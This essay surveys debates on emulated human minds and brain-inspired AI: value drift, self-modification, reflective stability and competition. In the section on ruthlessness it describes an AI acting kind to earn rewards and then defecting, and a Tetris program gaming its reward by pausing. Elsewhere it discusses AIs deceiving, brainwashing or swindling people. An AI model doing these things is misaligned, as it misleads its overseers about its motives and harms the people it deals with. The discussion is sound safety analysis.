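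Shulman sees potential benefits in superorganisms as well as a threat. Members who reliably share the same values could police one another's experiments and enforce treaties between distrustful countries. Without such coordination, he expects competition to push emulations to adopt changes that raise output but risk insanity or altered values. He therefore suggests choosing the first emulations for their benevolence and testing them carefully, so that any superorganisms that follow have better values.

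### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that ordinary property and contracts would bring most of the same gains. Before the company made a copy, the engineer could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and stop running when the copy could no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long faced a similar threat, since they starved if their land didn't yield enough. Hanson grants that this would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but he thinks the selection would be far too weak to produce devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop unrelated emulations from robbing or enslaving them, and applying those rights among copies of one person would cost little more.

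Hanson also argues that constant resetting holds back innovation. If one copy of the engineer spends ten years on databases and another spends ten years on graphics, it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into a single mind. A company that runs only brief copies of one all-rounder lacks such specialists. He concludes that groups with shared values might become somewhat larger than they are now, but not that they would take over the world.

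His objections are strong against the prediction that a single superorganism would run everything. They give less reason to expect human values to survive, because he accepts that competition would favour copies who don't mind how their lives end. This milder selection would change values more slowly than the kind Shulman describes, but in the same direction, and emulations could go through many rounds of it in a year.

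### Bostrom's warning

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two ways in which competition could remove what people value without reducing anyone's intelligence. In one, emulations hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, such as rented ones for arithmetic and language, until no conscious person is left. This would require brains whose parts separate fairly cleanly, and it would count as radical self-modification well before that point. In the other, humour, love, games and art, which helped human ancestors to survive or reproduce, no longer give an advantage, and the most successful emulations might be those who work constantly at dull tasks and want nothing else.

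Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a sign of a healthy mind, in the way a peacock's tail is a sign of a healthy body. Much of this display serves to attract mates, which emulations would not need because they reproduce by copying. An employer could also hire an auditor to inspect an emulation's abilities, which might be cheaper than judging them from her humour.

Perfect copying wouldn't prevent value drift. Computers can check that a copy is identical to the original, but the first emulations would already differ in how much they valued leisure, and the keenest workers among them would multiply. People also develop new attitudes as they learn. Even if the number who enjoyed life never fell, they could end up as a tiny share of the population with a tiny share of its wealth. Bostrom thinks a society could respond by taxing the most ruthless ways of competing and subsidising people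 who live more fully. If only some countries did so, the others would outgrow them, so he argues that this policy would require a single authority with power over the whole world. He says there is no strong reason to think competition will or won't go this way, and he wants to weaken people's confidence that evolution leads somewhere good.

### How much change is too much

Each of Bostrom's tireless workers could still have the values she had when she was scanned, and some people alive today are much like these workers. The fourth premise, as a claim about individuals, could therefore be true in a world that almost everyone would consider a disaster. Anyone who relies on it for reassurance has to specify which human values must survive and in how many people.

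Byrnes thinks it is possible to make an AI with a good character, and that it shouldn't count as a failure if nobody can predict what the AI will decide. In an online exchange with TsviBT, a writer on AI alignment, he imagined a universe in which superintelligent AI was impossible and nothing else threatened humanity's survival. People would hand the world to their children, as every generation has, without knowing what the children would do with it. They would try to bring them up well, and wouldn't say they had failed just because they couldn't prove that the children's values would last. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes treats value drift as a fact of human life and leans towards tolerating some of it in AI as well.

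TsviBT replied that guarantees were irrelevant. People can trust their children with the future largely because the children are human and so have human values. Someone who builds a new kind of mind can't assume it will have human values, and needs to understand reflective stability to understand what it does value. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build a successor, or rewrite itself into one, that thinks the same way in that respect. An agent that is satisfied with any good enough result can lack this stability, because it may build a successor that insists on the best possible result, expecting that to be good enough too. An easy-going engineer who puts her most driven copy in charge of the department does something similar, without editing anyone's mind.

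TsviBT argues in *TsviBT's Shortform* that a highly capable mind must be able to gain new knowledge, and that doing so changes it deeply. The mind's efforts to reach its goals also put pressure on every part of it, so on this account a feature will disappear unless something holds it in place. TsviBT concludes that anyone who wants a mind to keep a particular feature, such as not killing people, has to know what makes features last.

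The argument is more persuasive about newly designed AI than about an emulation, who starts out with human values for the same reason that children do. But the comparison with children is limited, because they live only for decades, grow up among people about as powerful as themselves, and die. Each generation also starts with new brains and much the same innate drives, so what one generation learns to want does not accumulate indefinitely in a single mind. The engineer might go on learning for thousands of years without a fresh start.

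Bostrom suggests a safety pact, which is like the engineer's arrangement to let a saved copy veto her edits, except that overseers she trusts could also undo past changes. He has self-modification in mind, but the engineer could extend the pact to changes that come from learning. Her overseers would then have to decide which effects of growing older to undo, and if they were strict, she could never change her mind about anything important. They could not prevent selection, because an employer could make more copies of people without a pact.

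How much value drift is acceptable in an emulated engineer depends partly on her job. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that even small flaws in an AI's motives can matter a great deal if it pursues long-term aims as hard as it can, and that there is much more room for error if it follows instructions safely. A company could tolerate considerable drift in an engineer who repairs software under supervision, but very little in one who decides which emulations to copy.

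## Looser copies of the brain, and competition from other AI

The company that emulated the engineer could instead build a mind for the same job without scanning anyone. Its staff would write a program based on what neuroscientists know about how brains learn and come to want things, then train it from scratch. This brain-inspired AI would resemble a brain, as an emulation does, but most of the argument that an emulation would be unlikely to remake itself depends on features that only a close copy has.

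### What the argument loses

The complexity premise is plausible because people might copy a brain before they understand it. But they can't build brain-inspired AI that way, because to write a program that learns as the cortex does, developers must know how the cortex learns. The premise assumes that nobody knows this. If developers do succeed, their AI can read their documentation of how it works.

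What the AI learned in training would still be stored in tables of numbers that nobody can read, so changing its learning rule later could scramble its memories, just as changing the engineer's might scramble hers. But the company would have a record of the training, so it could run the training again with a better rule written by the AI, whereas the engineer can't repeat her childhood. This would create a successor and leave the original AI unchanged, but that makes little difference to anyone worried about runaway improvement.

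Engineers also have good reason to keep parts separate, so they can test each one and replace those that fail. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes the source code of a brain-like AI as having a slot where programmers can put any reward function they like. Neuroscientists may need decades to find the circuits that make company rewarding to people, but the equivalent in the AI would be a labelled piece of code. The trained part of the AI might still be as tangled as a cortex, because nobody lays it out by hand.

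The premises about motive and values depend on the engineer having been a person before she was a program. She is wary of losing herself, and she loves her sister. A brain-inspired AI would have only the motives that its reward function and training gave it, so whether it stayed roughly human would depend on whether its builders had made it that way.

### Bostrom and Eth on three routes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that brain-inspired AI is probably the least safe kind to build. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, so it would be harder to give it particular values. It would also lack the safeguards, such as compassion, that an emulation inherits from a person.

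Bostrom worried that research on emulation would also produce the knowledge needed for brain-inspired AI. A government that funded emulation as the safer route might get the more dangerous technology instead. Even if emulation succeeded, someone would probably build other kinds of AI later, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions.

Daniel Eth (2017) compared the same three routes in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence and the Importance of Nanoscale Neural Probes*. He thought it would be better for emulations to arrive before AI designed from the ground up. Such AI would probably still be built after emulations, because it is less constrained than a brain and so more powerful. But emulations would have a better chance than biological people of building it safely, because they would think faster and might be more intelligent.

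Whether to push for emulation then depends on how often the attempt would produce a looser copy instead. Suppose, using invented figures, that the arrival of emulations carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and that building other AI afterwards carries a 20 per cent risk if emulations do it and a 40 per cent risk if biological people do it without them. If emulations come first, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent, which is better than 40. But suppose brain-inspired AI carries a 60 per cent risk. If the attempt at emulation produces it with probability p, the total risk is

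28 + 32p per cent

This exceeds 40 per cent once p is above 0.375. So people who agree on how dangerous each technology is could still disagree about whether to fund emulation.

Eth suggested keeping p low by developing probes that can measure the brain at the nanometre scale. He thought emulation was unlikely without such probes, because much of the brain's information processing happens inside cells, and that developing them would favour emulation over brain-inspired AI. But the same probes could show how synapses change as an animal learns, which a company building brain-inspired AI would want to know.

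### Human psychology as a guide

In 2017 David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly gave a more hopeful account of brain-inspired AI. They argued that if an AI imitates the essential computations of human thought, it is appropriate and even crucial to reason about it as one would about a person. Writers on AI risk usually warn against assuming that an AI will think like a person. Jilk and his co-authors also suggested that basic social drives may be essential for developing the AI's mental abilities, and could be a starting point for making it friendly.

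If they are right about the drives, an AI without them would be less capable, so a company would have a commercial reason to include them. Children learn much of what they know from other people. But someone can want to interact with people without wishing them well, as a confidence trickster may. Byrnes also mentions highly capable sociopaths, whose existence suggests that intelligence does not require much concern for others.

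Some researchers still share the general approach. *Position Paper* (2025) argues that expectations about the safety of advanced AI should draw much more on what scientists know about human and animal intelligence. But one of the 2017 paper's four authors has since abandoned its optimism. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, this author still endorses much of the paper's logic but not its conclusions, which were partly a compromise among the four. The author argues that human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so a brain-inspired AI probably won't have them. Even people who have these instincts behave well largely because of the societies they live in, and an AI would be in a very different position.

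The same author still recommends comparing AI with people, but now as a warning. People pursue goals, deceive one another and are sometimes dangerous in proportion to their abilities. Human psychology may therefore be a sound guide to brain-inspired AI and still give reason for concern.

### Ruthless by default

Byrnes thinks that brain-inspired AI would be ruthless unless its builders found a way to prevent this. *Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn that people who stand there get ice cream, and might join the queue if he wanted some. But he would feel no wish to fit in, and no pity if Ahmed looked sad. Understanding Ahmed's feelings would not change this, just as hunters can think about what an animal wants and still kill it.

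Byrnes thinks language models are partly protected because they first learn by imitating human writing, and people who write kindly are usually not planning a betrayal. A brain-like AI would instead learn its behaviour from rewards. It might act kindly because this earned rewards, then stop when it could gain more by doing something else. Good behaviour during testing would therefore be poor evidence of good motives. Builders also have to write the reward function as code, which may have loopholes. For example, one program meant to avoid losing at Tetris paused the game indefinitely.

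Byrnes describes an AI that does not learn by direct imitation. A company could combine brain-like learning with training on human text, and his argument gives less reason to expect that the resulting AI would be ruthless. But he thinks language models become more worrying as they learn more from rewards for succeeding at tasks, so the protection might fade as the company tried to make its AI more capable.

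### Sympathy and approval

As a remedy, Byrnes proposes writing something like human social drives into the reward function, focusing on sympathy and approval. His "sympathy reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. His "approval reward" makes it pleasant to think that an admired person thinks well of you, and in time it develops into pride in being, say, honest or helpful. He would try to leave out the human drives to enjoy enemies' suffering and to pick fights with them.

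Sympathy alone could be disastrous in a powerful AI, which might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips to make them happy. An AI that also took pride in respecting people's wishes would be less likely to do this, but if it mostly wanted to be admired, it might brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes hopes to find a balance. He argues that some middle range of strength for the sympathy drive should work, since an extremely weak drive does nothing and an extremely strong one overrides everything else. But that range may be too narrow for engineers to find, and a setting that works for a weak AI may fail when the AI is much more powerful.

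The drives also need the right targets. If an AI's idea of who deserves sympathy is too narrow, it could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. If the idea is too broad, the AI might care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources that people needed.

Nobody yet knows how to write such drives as code. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, describes a "symbol grounding problem". The engineer feels sad when she thinks of her sister in pain. Her genes built the circuits that make her sad, but they don't specify who her sister is or where in her cortex she would store that knowledge. Somehow the innate circuits still respond to the learned idea. Builders of an AI would have to find out how this works or invent a substitute, for instance by identifying the AI's concepts of human feelings and connecting them to its rewards by hand.

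Byrnes would most like to build an AI that is proud of working out the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. He thinks his own scrupulous honesty came from a strong dislike of being confused, and he would try to give an AI the same dislike. Simply rewarding it for its makers' approval would be riskier, because it is easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. He expects his plan to fail, and prefers it only because the others he can think of look worse.

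### When an AI can edit its own motives

An AI with human-like drives might still remove them, and could do so much more easily than the engineer could. Byrnes addresses this mainly in a footnote to his notes. He accepts that an AI could eventually undo its builders' choices by modifying itself or building successors. But he thinks his plans would be reflectively stable if they worked at all, meaning the AI would keep the motives it was given. He says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

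His optimism makes sense for an AI that judges each edit by its current motives, as Everitt's realistic agent does. If it is proud of being honest, it will be ashamed of an edit that would make it dishonest. Byrnes expects such an AI to use foresight to protect the values it considers important.

However, a mixture of drives is harder to protect than a single drive. Suppose the AI wants people to be happy and is also too proud to deceive them. Its sympathy gives it a reason to weaken its pride, because a few well-meant lies would make people happier, and its pride gives it a reason to weaken the sympathy that keeps tempting it to lie. People have similar conflicts, but they can't edit their drives directly, as the AI could. If the AI's safety depends on the balance between the two drives, either edit could make it dangerous.

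Byrnes also describes a dilemma about how firmly to lock in an AI's values. If its builders don't lock in a value such as opposition to torture, they can't predict what it will want after radical changes in technology and in its own understanding. If they do lock it in, they prevent moral growth and may get an AI that copes badly with those changes.

One reader of his notes suggested a compromise, in which the AI would predict where a series of self-modifications would lead before making any of them, and refuse to start if the series ended in torture. Gandhi could have used the same method to turn down the first pill. But the AI would have to predict the choices of later versions smarter than itself, and a small mistake about an early version could make its predictions about later ones useless.

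### Partial copies come before whole ones

Critics of emulation research have developed Bostrom's worry into an argument against the research. They agree that a true emulation would be very useful, but they expect that trying to make one would produce dangerous brain-inspired AI along the way.

The critics argue that to emulate a brain, researchers must model many kinds of cell, map the wiring, and reproduce the slow chemical and genetic changes that let a brain learn over hours and days. Some of these problems are much harder than others, so researchers will solve them one at a time over many years. Long before they solve the last one, they will know enough to build partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a patch of cortex learns. Such a model wouldn't be a person or have a person's values, but an AI company could use it to make a more capable system. The critics therefore expect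 the research to do harm from when researchers have solved about 5 per cent of the problems until they have solved about 95 per cent.

They consider and reject several ways to avoid this. A single project could keep its partial results secret, but it would probably leak before it finished. Researchers could try to copy the brain without learning anything about how it works, but a tool that copies a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex. Researchers could also model only the brain's fast electrical signals, but the resulting emulation couldn't form lasting memories or learn new ideas, so it would be about as useful as a chatbot.

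Researchers could also use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. The critics object that this would help AI companies and weaken the case for emulation. The resulting copy might behave just like the engineer for thirty seconds, then gradually become less like her as its artificial learning rules took effect. Finding a learning rule that works is much easier than finding the one her brain uses, so the copy might become intelligent without being humanlike.

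The assumption that AI companies would gain much from partial copies is doubtful. The critics accept that AI may have taken few ideas from neuroscience so far, but they say this is because neuroscience hasn't got very far. At least one company, Flourish, has raised about $500 million and hopes to find the brain's core algorithm. But AI has become very capable without that algorithm, so a partial copy may add less now than it would have ten years ago.

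Byrnes agrees that knowledge of the brain's learning algorithms is dangerous, but he makes an exception for mapping its wiring and encourages people to donate to that work. His plan for social drives would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions and moods. Nobody has such a model, but he thinks a complete wiring map of a human brain might provide one after a great deal of interpretation. A map may also reveal more about innate drives than about learning, because it shows which cells connect but not the rules for how those connections change. Whether the map would help safety more than capability depends on who interprets it first.

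The critics expect an emulation to modify her own mind. They hope that a trustworthy person, once emulated, would raise her own intelligence and then protect humanity from dangerous AI. They admit that she might damage her values by accident or that power might corrupt her, but they think the risk could be worth taking. An emulation who could not modify herself would be safer, but also a much less powerful ally.

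### Minds that are easy to change

An emulation who didn't modify herself would have to compete with AI whose design kept improving. In his 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that a human mind inside a computer would need a simulated body and would have to turn everything it worked with into something it could see or touch, whereas an AI made for the job would handle the data directly. He compared the human to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among dolphins.

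Moravec expected such a person to change to keep up. She might first replace the simulation of her body, and the parts of her mind that interpret the senses, with simpler programs that gave her much the same experience. She would still be at a disadvantage, so she might buy replacements for her inner mental processes from the AIs. She would gradually become much like them, and Moravec thought nobody could call the final result human.

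Each of Moravec's steps replaces part of a brain. If brains are too complex and interconnected for that, the engineer can't keep up this way and will fall behind. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that this might happen to very close copies of the brain. They add that some of the advantages builders want may require a very non-human design, so even brain-inspired AI might lose to less human-like AI.

An early lead would not protect her for long. Suppose she has used up her worthwhile tweaks and does 1.16 times as much work as when the company scanned her. A rival AI does a tenth of her original work for the same money, but its output doubles every year. It overtakes her in about three and a half years, or just under seven if it starts at a hundredth. Cheaper computers don't help her keep her lead, because the rival runs on them too.

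Thinking faster might not be enough either. Everitt and colleagues report Toby Walsh's argument that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Walsh was questioning whether faster computers would make AI cleverer than people. But the engineer might be in the dog's position against an AI that understood things she could not, and that AI could also run faster.

Someone who loses her job to more advanced AI could still survive. Hanson compares people in a world of advanced AI to the old, who keep their savings even though younger people could join together and take the money. He thinks that if AIs get what they want mainly through trade, humans need only make sure that the AIs obey the law and respect property. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the less comforting example of Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million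 by 1924. The horses that lost their work could have kept it at a low enough wage, but that wage would no longer have paid for their feed.

Horses are a poor comparison for an emulation with savings, because horses owned nothing. The emulation could make her money last by running slowly. But a much cleverer AI might legally take her savings. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that such an AI could trick people into a series of trades that left them with almost nothing. An emulation who lost her savings this way would have to choose between a risky redesign and being switched off, and even a cautious person might choose the redesign.

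Competition also threatens Byrnes's plan. He assumes that once one group has built a brain-like AI, others will build their own within a year or two, perhaps within months. Some of those groups will leave out social drives if including them makes an AI even slightly less profitable. He therefore wants the first well-motivated AI to help protect the world from dangerous rivals within months, and he thinks this may require drastic and unpopular measures.

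### The order of arrival

Hanson could leave most of this competition out of *The Age of Em* because he assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had progressed towards human ability in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At that rate, going all the way would take 200 to 400 years. He expected emulations within about a century, when other AI would be a quarter to half of the way there.

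AI has advanced far faster than brain emulation. Nobody has fully emulated even a worm, but by late 2026 language models can discuss almost any subject, write working software and prove new mathematical theorems. As *Position Paper* points out, the most successful systems are based on statistics rather than biology, so they didn't need advances in neuroscience to get this far.

"Halfway to human ability" has no exact meaning, and AI is uneven, so a system that can prove a theorem may still misread a simple picture. But on any reasonable reading, other AI is well ahead of Hanson's schedule, and emulations would almost certainly have to compete with it from the start.

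Hanson's mistake about timing does not directly affect his reasons for thinking that emulations could make only small tweaks to themselves. It does make this limit less likely to last, because capable AI could do much of the neuroscience needed to overcome it. The limit would also do less to prevent an explosion of self-improvement, because other AI that can improve itself will do so whether or not emulations can.

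Advanced AI might also make emulation possible sooner, but Byrnes doubts this would help in an emergency where someone had already built a brain-like AI and nobody had scanned a human brain. People would then have a couple of years at most to get the AI to invent the scanning technology. The only way he can see to do this is for the AI to design nanobots that enter a person's brain, scan trillions of synapses and send out the results. He would much rather people waited to build brain-like AI until they can scan brains.
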